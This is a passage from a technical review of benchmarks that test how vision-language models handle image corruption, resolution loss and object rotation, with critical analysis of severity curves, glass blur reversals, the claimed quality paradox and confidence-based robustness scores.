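Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*. Their benchmark, MLLM-IC, covers 34 capabilities, such as recognising objects or reasoning about them, and tests each under 40 types of corruption, applied at five levels. They tested eleven models, including the proprietary GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The results below are score drops, in points, on a smaller version of the benchmark with 50 questions per capability.

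| Corruption group | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 13.4 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Compression | 13.0 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| Texture change | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Noise | 11.8 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Shape change | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Occlusion | 3.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Weather | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Colour | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
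| Geometric | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The average understates the effect on capable models because it includes MiniGPT-4, which answered only 27.7% of the clean questions correctly and did slightly better with corruption.

In MLLM-IC, geometric changes do the least damage, which seems to contradict VLM-RobustBench. Much of the conflict comes from how the two benchmarks classify distortions. Qiu, Kan and colleagues use "geometric" for a single transformation of the whole picture, such as a rotation, and put distortions that vary from region to region under "shape change". Saxena and colleagues count elastic warping as geometric. Both benchmarks suggest that models tolerate a uniform turn or slant fairly well but have more trouble when different parts of a picture move in different ways.

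The disagreement over compression probably comes from the severity levels. Saxena and colleagues stop at a JPEG quality of 20. Qiu, Kan and colleagues divide any setting with a fixed range into five steps across that range, which for JPEG quality would presumably include much lower values. For settings without a fixed range, their top level is the strongest corruption at which people can still recognise the image. This is a better way to set the limit than judging by appearance alone, although a recognisable image may still have lost the relevant detail.

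The loss also depends on the task. Qiu, Kan and colleagues found that going from the mildest to the strongest blur reduced DeepSeek-VL's performance by 0.25 on recognising objects and their parts, but by 0.17 on spatial perception.

Both rankings differ from Qiu, Zhu and colleagues' 2022 ranking. They tested models such as CLIP and BLIP on matching pictures with captions, and found zoom blur the most harmful corruption and glass blur and brightness changes the mildest. Matching a caption often requires only the gist of a scene, which remains clear when glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels. The task may therefore explain much of the difference, although the models and settings also changed. At the strongest level on MMBench, zoom blur still lowers scores about twice as much as glass blur (11.7 points against 5.7), so the rankings disagree most about mild glass blur.

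### Losing resolution

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of image size. They collected 1,200 questions about pictures more than 1,344 pixels wide and high, after discarding questions that both GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5-72B could answer without the image. They then shrank each picture so that its longer side was one of twelve lengths, from 1,344 pixels down to 112, and tested eight models.

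Halving the images' width and height did little harm, and most of the loss in accuracy came at smaller sizes. When the longer side was cut from 1,344 pixels to 672, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 59.0%, Qwen2.5-VL's from 59.9% to 57.5% and GPT-4o's from 56.7% to 53.4%. At 112 pixels, where less than 1% of the original pixels remain, the three scored 42.0%, 36.2% and 42.3%.

Almost all of the loss from low resolution also fell on certain tasks. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against pixel length for each kind of question. Over the whole range, the line rises by about 46 points for reading text and about 2 for coarse perception (questions about the overall scene). A benchmark heavy in text will therefore show a much larger loss from low resolution than one made of scene questions.

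Li and colleagues also conclude that models that process a large image at its own size are more accurate but less stable than models that cut it into tiles. Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL use the first method, and LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL-2.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6 use the second. The results for these five models only partly support the conclusion. MiniCPM-o-2.6 lost 22.2 points between the largest and smallest sizes, more than Kimi-VL's 20.4, and it also scored higher than Kimi-VL at full size. The measure of instability adds up every change in score between neighbouring sizes, so a model counts as less stable if it benefits from a sharper picture. Qwen2.5-VL's total is 29.9 points, of which 23.7 are its overall improvement from 112 to 1,344 pixels.

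Small pictures also produce fewer visual tokens, which could itself reduce accuracy. To test this, Li and colleagues added blank padding around 224-pixel pictures, which gives the model more tokens but no more detail. Accuracy without padding was 44.5%, the same as Qwen2.5-VL's score in their main results. Padding raised it to at most 45.3%, and the most padding lowered it to 44.0%. Doubling the pictures' size with a super-resolution model, which fills in plausible detail, raised accuracy to 47.3%. True 448-pixel versions reached 53.2%, so lost detail matters much more than the number of tokens.

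These results also make the effect of upsampling harder to explain. Enlarging a picture, at least with a good super-resolution model, helped Qwen2.5-VL slightly, but the strongest "upsampling" lowered the score of its successor, Qwen3-VL, by nearly 29 points.

### Moving and turning objects

Ordinary photographs also vary in where an object appears and which way it faces. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces V2R-Bench and uses it to test 21 models on such variations with 428,000 images. The basic tasks show an object or an arrow at different positions, sizes and angles, and against different backgrounds. The model must identify which of 90 classes the object belongs to or which of eight directions the arrow points in.

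Object-naming scores were low throughout. Across positions, GPT-4o named 31.5% of objects and 78.2% of arrow directions correctly, while Qwen2-VL-7B managed 5.9% and 40.2%. Across orientations, GPT-4o scored 29.8% and 77.2%, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 6.7% and 42.7%. With changed backgrounds, GPT-4o scored 26.7% and 79.9%. Models did better near the edges of the picture than in the middle. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, identified 35.9% of arrow directions in the outer area and 27.2% in the centre. LLaVA's accuracy fell as objects shrank to about a hundredth of the picture, then levelled off near its minimum.

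These numbers are hard to compare with results from a severity sweep. A model that names 6% of objects correctly can barely get worse, so its failures may have little to do with position. The benchmark's robustness score mainly measures how stable a model's answers are, and one version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 96.8 out of 100 for position while naming only 1.7% of the objects.

Llama 3.2 11B and InternVL-Mono also have identical accuracies in all eight columns of the main table, which is a surprising coincidence. In the same table, LLaVA-1.5 scores 5.6% on objects across positions, but another table gives 1.8% in the centre and 1.9% near the edges. The average should fall between those two figures unless the tables use different images. The individual scores are weak evidence until someone reproduces them. The broader finding, that a change of position or angle can change an answer, is easier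 to believe, and the flips in VLM-RobustBench are consistent with it.

### Are patches to blame?

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how vision encoders divide images into patches. In training, an encoder learns what patches of ordinary images look like. Elastic warping and glass blur rearrange the pixels inside each patch and push some across its border, so the encoder may produce vectors unlike those it learned to use. They suggest that resampling has the same effect because it adds interpolation artefacts. Darkening and compression leave the edges of objects in place, so the patches stay familiar. They did not test this hypothesis.

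Mild glass blur is the best evidence for this explanation. It lowered every model's MMBench score by between 5.6 and about 10.8 points, although the picture looks only slightly damaged and presumably still contains the information needed to answer most of the questions. Fan and colleagues also attribute the failures in V2R-Bench to patches and the labels that mark each patch's position.

Their own measurements, however, suggest that the information is lost at a later stage. They trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read an arrow's direction from a model's internal vectors. On vectors from the vision encoder, the probes were right 82.6% of the time for LLaVA-1.5 and 96.4% for InternVL. After the projector, accuracy fell to 11.7% and 33.9%. If the probes worked, the encoder preserved the direction and the projector lost it. But 11.7% is slightly worse than guessing among eight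 directions, so the probe itself may have failed. Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model, stayed at 100%.

Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. Rotation changes the contents of nearly every patch but does only moderate harm. Noise also disturbs patches, and *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* lists it among the alterations that move CLIP's image vectors the most, yet Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 handle it fairly well. If all four model families use patches, then patches alone can't explain why Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 do worse on noise.

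If models simply did better on corruptions that are common in their training data, the ranking would be much the same. The web is full of compressed and dark photographs, but hardly anyone uploads a picture taken through frosted glass. A model could therefore do poorly on such pictures because it was trained on few of them, whatever the design of its encoder.

*Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some corruptions disturb an object's shape and others its texture, leading to different mistakes. A model shown a damaged picture of a dog might answer "wolf" in one case and "bear" in the other. The paper's method corrects for this by comparing the model's answer on the full picture with its answers on an edge drawing and a shuffled jigsaw of the same picture. On classification with two corruptions at once, this raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy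 from 45.5% to 57.3%. An older method that uses only a noisy copy of the picture reached 54.3%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on separating shape from texture.

Shifting pictures slightly would be a simple test of the patch hypothesis. Gemma 3's patches are 14 pixels wide, so moving its 896-pixel input sideways by 7 pixels would change where every vertical patch border falls in the picture while losing only a thin strip of the image. If accuracy barely changed, the position of the borders could not matter much, though unfamiliar contents within the patches still might.

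To test the patch hypothesis, researchers would need two models with the same language model and training data, one with a patch-based encoder and the other with a convolutional network, which scans the picture through small overlapping windows. They would first have people answer the same questions about warped and noisy pictures, then choose levels of warping and noise that leave the answers equally visible. If patches make models vulnerable to warping, the convolutional model should lose clearly less accuracy on warped pictures but have no such advantage on noisy ones. If warping reduced both models' accuracy by the same amount, patches would be an unlikely cause.

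## Does accuracy fall steadily as severity rises?

On average, accuracy falls steadily as severity rises. The flip rates that Saxena and colleagues report for nine models on MMBench imply average drops of about 0.7 points at the low level, 1.9 at the middle level and 4.6 at the high level. Of the 378 combinations of model and graded corruption (nine models, 42 corruptions), accuracy fell by at most one point in 304 at the low level, but in only 94 at the high level. Individual corruptions follow this pattern less consistently, and one does the most harm at its lowest level.

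### Four shapes

A severity curve plots accuracy against severity level for one model and one corruption. The table gives the accuracy drops for six such curves, in points on MMBench, averaged over the three instruction-following Qwen3-VL models.

| Corruption | Low | Mid | High | Average of the levels | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 14.7 | Steep |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 5.4 | Steep |
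| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.6 | Steep, but lower |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 2.2 | Late collapse |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Flat |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 | Reversed |

Zoom blur and glass blur cause nearly the same average drop in accuracy, but zoom blur becomes more harmful with each severity level while glass blur becomes less harmful. Slight zoom blur lowers accuracy by 0.6 points and slight glass blur by 7.0, a difference that the averages don't show. ImageNet-C's corruption error doesn't show it either, because it adds up the errors over all levels.

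For upsampling, the average score is close to the score at the middle level but is a poor guide to the other two. The software appears from the scores to crop the enlarged picture. If so, the three levels keep about 44%, 11% and 3% of its area, and accuracy should fall steeply. For JPEG compression, the average describes every level tested well, though the tests stop at a quality setting of 20.

Pixelation lowers accuracy by 2.2 points on average, but this doesn't match the loss at any of the three severity levels. Blocks two pixels wide barely affect the Qwen3-VL models, while blocks five pixels wide lower their accuracy by 6.1 points, so the substantial losses begin somewhere between those sizes. InternVL3.5 also drops sharply only at the highest level, with losses of 0.6, 1.6 and 13.0 points. In general, the type of corruption seems to determine how the loss grows with severity, while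 the model determines how large the loss is. For example, medium shot noise lowers InternVL3.5's accuracy by 6.0 points, more than the strongest shot noise lowers Qwen3-VL's.

Testing more severity levels would show whether a late collapse is really sudden. Li and colleagues tested twelve image sizes in Res-Bench, and accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.0% with images 672 pixels long, then 58.4%, 57.1%, 51.7%, 48.2% and 42.0% as the length shrank in steps of 112 pixels. Testing only 1,344, 672 and 112 pixels would have made the fall look sudden.

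### How often is the order broken?

Saxena and colleagues found that a higher severity level did less harm than the level below it at least once in 114 of 378 curves on MMBench (30.2%) and 212 of 378 on MMMU-Pro (56.1%). They also computed a rank correlation for each curve, which equals 1 if the drop in accuracy grows at every level, −1 if it shrinks at every level, and averages 0 if the order is random. The mean was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. They conclude that visual severity is an unreliable guide to difficulty, particularly on MMMU-Pro.

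On MMMU-Pro, 56.1% of curves break the expected order, in which the accuracy drop grows with severity. If severity had no effect, about five in six (83%) would break it, because three unequal drops can come in six orders and only one rises throughout. Severity therefore does affect accuracy, though the effect doesn't show up in every curve.

If a third of the MMMU-Pro curves always kept the right order and the rest came out in random order, the violation rate would be about 56% and the mean rank correlation about 0.33, almost exactly the published values. Other mixtures could produce the same pair of numbers, but this one is plausible because so many corruptions barely affect MMMU-Pro scores. The average drops are about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 points, so the steps between levels are smaller than the sampling error of a single drop, which is about 1.1 points on 324 questions. On MMBench, the same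 reasoning would put about 36% of the curves in random order and predict a correlation of 0.64. The published 0.71 is a little higher, so more of the violations there are probably swaps between neighbouring levels.

The preprint defines a violation in two slightly different ways. In the main text, two equal drops in a row don't count as a violation. In the caption of the results table, a violation is any curve whose drop "does not strictly increase", which would include ties. For example, InternVL3.5-4B loses 7.3 points to solarisation at both the low and middle levels and 14.9 at the high level, which is a violation only under the caption's definition.

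The published rates don't show which rule produced them. Ties are probably common on MMMU-Pro, where one question is worth 0.3 points and many drops are close to zero. If two equally harmful levels tied one time in ten, about 78% of curves would have violations by chance under the text's rule, and about 88% under the caption's. The published 56.1% is well below both, so the choice of rule doesn't change the conclusion.

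Counting violations also penalises sweeps with more levels. In Res-Bench, seven of the eight models lose accuracy at least once as the picture gets larger, so only MiniCPM-o-2.6 would pass this test. Yet Li and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.895 to 1.000 for the same eight models. Of the 15 dips, 13 occur between sizes of 896 pixels or more, where accuracy has nearly stopped changing. Most are under one point. A dip that small counts as much as a large reversal, so the violation rate is a poor summary of how a model responds to damage.

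### Which reversals are real?

A reversal should be about twice its standard error to count as real. Saxena and colleagues don't report what share of answers switches between right and wrong from one corrupted run to the other. If that share is between 4% and 10%, a reversal in one model has to exceed roughly 1.3 to 2.1 points on MMBench, or 2.2 to 3.4 points on MMMU-Pro, to meet this standard.

Accuracy mostly does not fall steadily as solarisation becomes more severe. The average accuracy loss for Qwen3-VL models dips from 5.5 points at the low level to 5.0 at the middle level, then rises to 9.0 at the high level. Several models from other families show a similar dip. But the largest known dip in any one model is 1.2 points, and the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-14B rises slightly between the low and middle levels.

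Glass blur is much more consistent. On MMMU-Pro, the middle level did less harm than the low level for all nine models. The same was true on MMBench for every model except Molmo2-8B, which lost 6.3 points at the low level and 6.7 at the middle level. Many of the individual differences are too small to trust on their own, but Gemma 3 lost 10.7 points on MMBench at the low level and 5.5 at the high level, a difference far larger than the likely error. The nine models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the same reversal on two benchmarks.

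### Why would more glass blur do less harm?

Glass blur both blurs an image and scrambles its pixels. YAMLE, a machine-learning software library, has a version adapted from the original ImageNet-C code. It blurs the picture, swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, and blurs the result again. Separate settings control the blur width, how far a pixel can move and the number of rounds of swapping. For ordinary photographs, the blur width rises from 0.7 to 1.5 pixels across the five severity levels, and the maximum distance a pixel can move rises from 1 pixel to 4.

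VLM-RobustBench's published schedule varies only the blur width, which is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 pixels at the three levels. If the distance and the number of rounds stay fixed, every level scrambles the pixels by the same amount, and the higher levels then smooth over more of the scrambling. This is an inference from the schedule that only the benchmark's code could confirm, but common software does work this way. In *GlassBlur*, from the popular image-altering library Albumentations, the maximum distance is a separate setting that stays at its default of 4 pixels when only the blur width is changed.

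By a rough calculation, the effect could be large. If the swaps act like independent noise on each pixel, the final blur leaves about 64% of that noise at the low severity level, 31% at the middle and 22% at the high. The first blur adds to this effect, because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike before they are swapped.

At its lowest level, plain Gaussian blur has a radius of 0.5 pixels, about the same as the blur in low-level glass blur. The Gaussian blur slightly raised average accuracy on MMMU-Pro, while low-level glass blur lowered it by 5.5 points. Blur of that strength is therefore almost certainly harmless, and the drop must come from the pixels that glass blur also swaps.

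If this explanation is right, the levels are in the wrong order for scrambling, and the reversed curve is not evidence that models cope better with worse pictures. "Low severity" would also be a misleading name, because with a fixed distance of 4 pixels, that level would move pixels as far as level 5 of ImageNet-C does, with only a third of the blur to hide the scrambling. A sweep that kept the blur at 0.5 pixels and raised the distance from 1 to 4 pixels would test the explanation. If it is right, accuracy should fall with each step.

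### Can a worse picture raise accuracy?

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, make a bolder claim. They argue that some models do better on pictures that people would consider degraded. They applied noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to the images in several benchmarks, including MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about figures, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. These are the accuracies of their three main models, in percent:

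| Images | MathVista: LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA: LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.3 | 26.5 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 63.8 | 77.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.2 | 29.8 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 59.1 | 65.5 |
| Motion blur | 24.4 | 25.2 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 61.4 |
| Defocus blur | 24.4 | 25.7 | 56.5 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Snow | 24.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
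| Fog | 24.8 | 30.7 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 62.7 | 73.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 gained a little on MathVista under all five degradations, and LLaVA-1.6 gained up to 4.2 points under three of them. Qwen2.5-VL lost between 4 and 9 points under four degradations, and its score did not change under fog. On TextVQA, every model lost accuracy under every degradation. The two models that gained on MathVista had answered only about a quarter of its clean questions correctly, so they had little accuracy to lose when the images got worse.

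LLaVA-1.5's average gain of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. MathVista's usual test subset has 1,000 questions, and if a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error would be 1 point. All five gains are also measured against the same clean score, which may have been low by chance. LLaVA-1.6's gains under noise and fog are harder to explain by chance.

The data may contain errors, however. For two other models, Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, the fog scores are identical to the clean scores in every category of MathVista and of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. Fog that changed the pictures would almost certainly have changed at least one score, so either the fog was missing or someone copied the wrong rows. The LLaVA fog scores differ from the clean ones, so the same error can't fully explain them.

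Scores on clean images also vary between repeated measurements. LLaVA-1.5 scores 357.85 on the reasoning part of the MME benchmark in one table and 316.43 in another. This 41-point gap is larger than the effect of any of the five degradations on the same score.

Xing and colleagues attribute the gains to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to an answer. They compared LLaVA-1.5's attention to image regions when it answered a question with its attention when it was asked for a general description. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, degradation generally concentrated this relative attention on fewer regions, and stronger degradation concentrated it more. They infer that the model's attention is better focused on the relevant regions.

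More concentrated attention isn't necessarily better, and the accuracies for the same model and benchmark don't support the inference. On ScienceQA's image questions, LLaVA-1.5 gained between 0.2 and 0.7 points under noise and the two blurs, but lost about 1.4 under snow and 1.3 under fog. Its average fell by 0.3 points. The other evidence is one image token from a single picture of a germinating plant, which can illustrate the explanation but hardly supports it. Xing and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into words, and the token came out as "plants" when the picture was noisy but as something irrelevant when it was clean.

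They then tried to give each model the image quality it prefers. Software that restores damaged photographs did not reliably help, though some of those results look like technical failures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for instance, scored exactly 0% on ScienceQA's image questions after every kind of restoration. Their own method, VQ-TTT, adds an adjustable filter in front of the vision encoder. For an image $v$ and a blurred copy $v * K_\sigma$, the model receives

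$$v' = (1+b)\,v - b\,(v * K_\sigma).$$

A positive $b$ sharpens the picture and a negative $b$ blurs it. While the model is in use, the method learns $b$, the blur width $\sigma$ and about 100,000 extra parameters in the encoder's first two layers. It has no access to the correct answers, so it adjusts these values to make the model's predictions more confident. That can help if the model already leans towards the right answer, but it can also increase the model's confidence in a wrong one.

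VQ-TTT raised MathVista accuracy by 1.1 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.0 for LLaVA-1.6. The largest gain was 2.7 points, for LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU, and both models got slightly worse on MME's reasoning questions. All of these tests used undamaged images, so they don't show whether the method protects a model against corruption.

VLM-RobustBench offers little evidence that degrading images generally improves accuracy. A few corruptions, including slight darkening on MMBench and a small colour shift on MMMU-Pro, raised average accuracy across its nine models, but always by less than half a point. Saxena and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from such small gains. The share of corruption settings that raised accuracy on MMMU-Pro ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 74% for Qwen3-VL-4B. A general benefit from degraded images would not easily explain such a wide spread.

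Mild damage probably often makes no difference, and when a model makes little use of the picture, its accuracy is about as likely to rise slightly as to fall. Particular models may still make small real gains on particular tasks. Even a real gain can mislead, because Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers worse. To check whether a gain is real, researchers could use half of a benchmark to pick the most helpful degradation for each model, then measure its effect on the other half, with a separate clean score for each half. If LLaVA-1.6 really reads figures better through fog, most of its 4-point gain should also appear in the second half.

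## What can change while accuracy stays the same?

If blur cut a model's probability for "a clipboard" from 0.85 to 0.45 but "a clipboard" remained its top answer, accuracy would not change. Sui and colleagues built the benchmark Bench-C to measure such changes. The July 2026 version has 849 multiple-choice questions, and they corrupted each question's image in 19 ways at five levels each. They tested 13 open-weight models on the resulting 80,655 question-image pairs.

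### Questions chosen because they are fragile

Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks. They ran three small models (Moondream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) on each question and noted the answers at the five levels of each corruption. If a question has $K$ options and option $k$ receives a share $\pi_k$ of the five answers, the variation is

$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\Big(1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2\Big).$$

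The variation score is 0 if the model gives the same answer at every level. With four options, a model that picks B three times and A and C once each gets 0.75. Sui and colleagues first kept only the 1,750 questions on which all three models varied their answers. They then gave each question a bonus for being unlike those already picked, and kept the questions whose variation score and bonus added up to more than the average.

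The results therefore don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. Many everyday questions, such as whether a photograph was taken indoors, have answers that moderate blur would never change, and the selection removes most of them. Maps, charts and web pages take up a larger share of Bench-C than of the original 4,000 questions. The choice of small models also matters somewhat, since repeating the variation filter with only two of the three would keep between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions.

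### Scoring the probabilities behind an answer

Bench-C's score uses two quantities, both computed from the probabilities $p_k$ that a model gives to the $K$ options. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

$$S = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}.$$

The first quantity is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. The second quantity, $C$, is the gap between confidence and correctness. It equals one minus the top option's probability if that option is right, and the probability itself if it is wrong, so a confident mistake produces a large gap.

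For each question, $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ are the corrupted values minus the clean ones. The Robustness Alignment Score is

$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive score means that confidence fits correctness better after the corruption. The first product is an overconfidence penalty, which applies when the gap widens and the probabilities become more concentrated. The second is a hesitation penalty, which applies when the gap narrows but the probabilities spread out.

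In these invented examples, A is always the right option:

| Change | Clean probabilities (A, B, C, D) | Corrupted probabilities | $\Delta C$ | $\Delta S$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right with less support | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.40 | +0.43 | −0.40 |
| Becomes confidently wrong | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.025, 0.025 | +0.75 | −0.11 | −0.84 |
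| Becomes hesitantly right | 0.20, 0.70, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.15 | +0.23 | +0.12 |

In the first row, the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.55. The probabilities also spread out, so neither penalty applies and the score is −0.40, although accuracy has not changed.

### Most of the loss still comes from changed answers

Sui and colleagues sorted the results from all 13 models by whether the answer was right before and after corruption. The last column is each group's share multiplied by its average score.

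| Clean → corrupted | Share of pairs | Average score | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 | −0.009 |

Accuracy falls by 7.2 points, the difference between the two middle shares. The overall score is −0.080, and on these questions only about a fifth of that is hidden damage, which comes from the first and last rows, where accuracy does not change. Answers that stay right lose 0.019 on average, so a loss of 0.40 like the one in the example must be unusual.

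Ranking the models by the score also gives almost the same order as ranking them by the drop in accuracy. Eight of the 13 models hold the same place in both rankings, and none moves by more than two places. Sui and colleagues report larger disagreements because they compare the score with accuracy on corrupted images, which depends heavily on how good a model was to begin with.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that damage to an input can also change a model's internal vectors without changing its answer. Larger models were more accurate in those tests, but their vectors shifted at least as much as those of smaller models. A shift isn't necessarily harmful, since a darker picture should produce somewhat different vectors.

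### Why does damage correct some wrong answers?

As corruption gets stronger, the average score falls further on questions that a model first answered correctly and rises, by a smaller amount, on those it first got wrong. Sui and colleagues interpret the newly correct answers as instability, and their published averages support this.

Across the 13 models, corruption changed the chosen option in about 23.8% of pairs. Given the shares in the table, this means it changed 23% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer made it right about 41% of the time. If a question has four options, picking at random from the other three would correct a wrong answer 33% of the time. Most of the corrections could therefore be luck, although some questions may not have four options. Stronger corruption changes more answers, which produces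 more lucky corrections and even more losses.

A second explanation is that a damaged image makes the model rely more on what pictures usually show. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open-weight models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They blurred the pictures at a fixed input size for seven of the models, and under the strongest blur these models favored the answer shown in the image 20 to 48 percentage points less often. Clearer images also helped GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon follow the picture. Relying on the usual answer produces errors in these tests, but it could help a model that has misread a detail in an ordinary photograph, where the usual answer is often true. That may explain why corrections are somewhat more common than chance, but Vankadaru and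 DuTell did not test it.

Sui and colleagues also tracked individual questions through the five severity levels, which gave 209,703 sequences. Suppose a model reads a street name correctly on the clean map and at levels 1 and 2, but fails at level 3. The loss is temporary if the model recovers at level 4 and persistent if it stays wrong through level 5. Persistent losses had worse scores than temporary ones. In most models the probabilities spread out during a persistent loss, but Gemma 3's became more concentrated, so its confidence rose while its answers were wrong. The labels depend on the highest level tested, because a model that first fails at level 5 has no later level at which to recover.

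### Qwen2.5-VL, Falcon2 and mPLUG-Owl3

Three models show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Falcon2 | mPLUG-Owl3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7% | 44.1% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy under corruption | 55.2% | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Drop (points) | 11.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Chosen option unchanged | 75.3% | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| Robustness Alignment Score | −0.118 | −0.058 | −0.049 |

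Of the 13 models, Qwen2.5-VL has the highest clean accuracy, the largest drop under corruption and the worst score. It is still the most accurate on corrupted inputs, slightly ahead of Kimi-VL, so it is the best choice of the three models here for anyone who only wants correct answers.

Falcon2 has the smallest drop in accuracy, 4.0 points against 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, but it changes its answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-VL does. Its accuracy drops less because it starts with fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones that a change might correct. If guessing would get 25% right, Falcon2 loses 21% of its accuracy above that level and Qwen2.5-VL loses 28%, a much narrower gap. mPLUG-Owl3 is a better example of stability than Falcon2 because it changes its answers least often and has the best score of the 13 models.

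### What the score takes for granted

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 0.6 confidence are correct 60% of the time. Sui and colleagues don't assume that option probabilities are calibrated, and they warn against comparing them across model families, but they rank models by a score built from those probabilities. Suppose another model ranked the options in the first invented example identically, but its raw option scores were half as large, making its probabilities flatter. The probability of A would fall from 0.58 to 0.35, and the score would be −0.22 instead of −0.40. Score differences between models may partly reflect how sharp their probabilities usually are.

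A model can also score worse for appropriately lowering its confidence when its accuracy falls. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on clean images, always with 0.85 confidence, and right 60% of the time on blurred ones, always with 0.60 confidence. It is calibrated in both conditions, but its average gap grows from 0.255 to 0.48, for a score of −0.225 before any penalties. A second model loses the same accuracy but keeps its confidence at 0.85. Its gap grows only to 0.43, for a score of −0.175, so the overconfident model looks more robust. Squaring each gap before averaging, as the Brier score does, would rank the calibrated model ahead on the blurred images (0.24 against 0.30, where lower is better). Sui and colleagues say that their gap is not a measure of calibration.

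Option probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. An evaluator can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the replies, and counting how often each option comes up. Testing Qwen3-VL-Plus with one corruption type, Sui and colleagues got an average score of −0.036 this way and −0.037 from the actual probabilities. The agreement is encouraging, but the test used only about 100 questions. Sampling 20 replies to every corrupted pair in Bench-C would take 1.6 million queries per model. Even then, the estimate of a true probability of 0.85 would have a standard error of 0.08, so small losses of support would be visible only in averages over many questions.

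### Do models express doubt about damaged images?

A model can be asked how confident it is, but its answers have been a poor guide to its accuracy. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested this with GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus under noise, blur and JPEG compression. On 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption became more severe, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable and higher than accuracy. These are old models and the test was small, but later work on small open-weight models found much the same.

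Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence with the average probability of the tokens in its answer. Stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, including severe darkness, where accuracy was 22%. Token probability usually separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but it also failed in severe darkness. The evidence is limited, because each condition had only 100 pictures and the model made only one mistake on the clean set. The 22% is also uncertain, because Ferdous's second study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), reports 60% for the same model and degree of darkening, with a different prompt and more lenient answer matching.

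That second study also shows that a model's confidence can become a worse guide to whether its answers are right while its accuracy changes little, on both undamaged and damaged pictures. Storing the 2-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points. But the chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one fell from 95% to 80%, when random guessing would give 50%.

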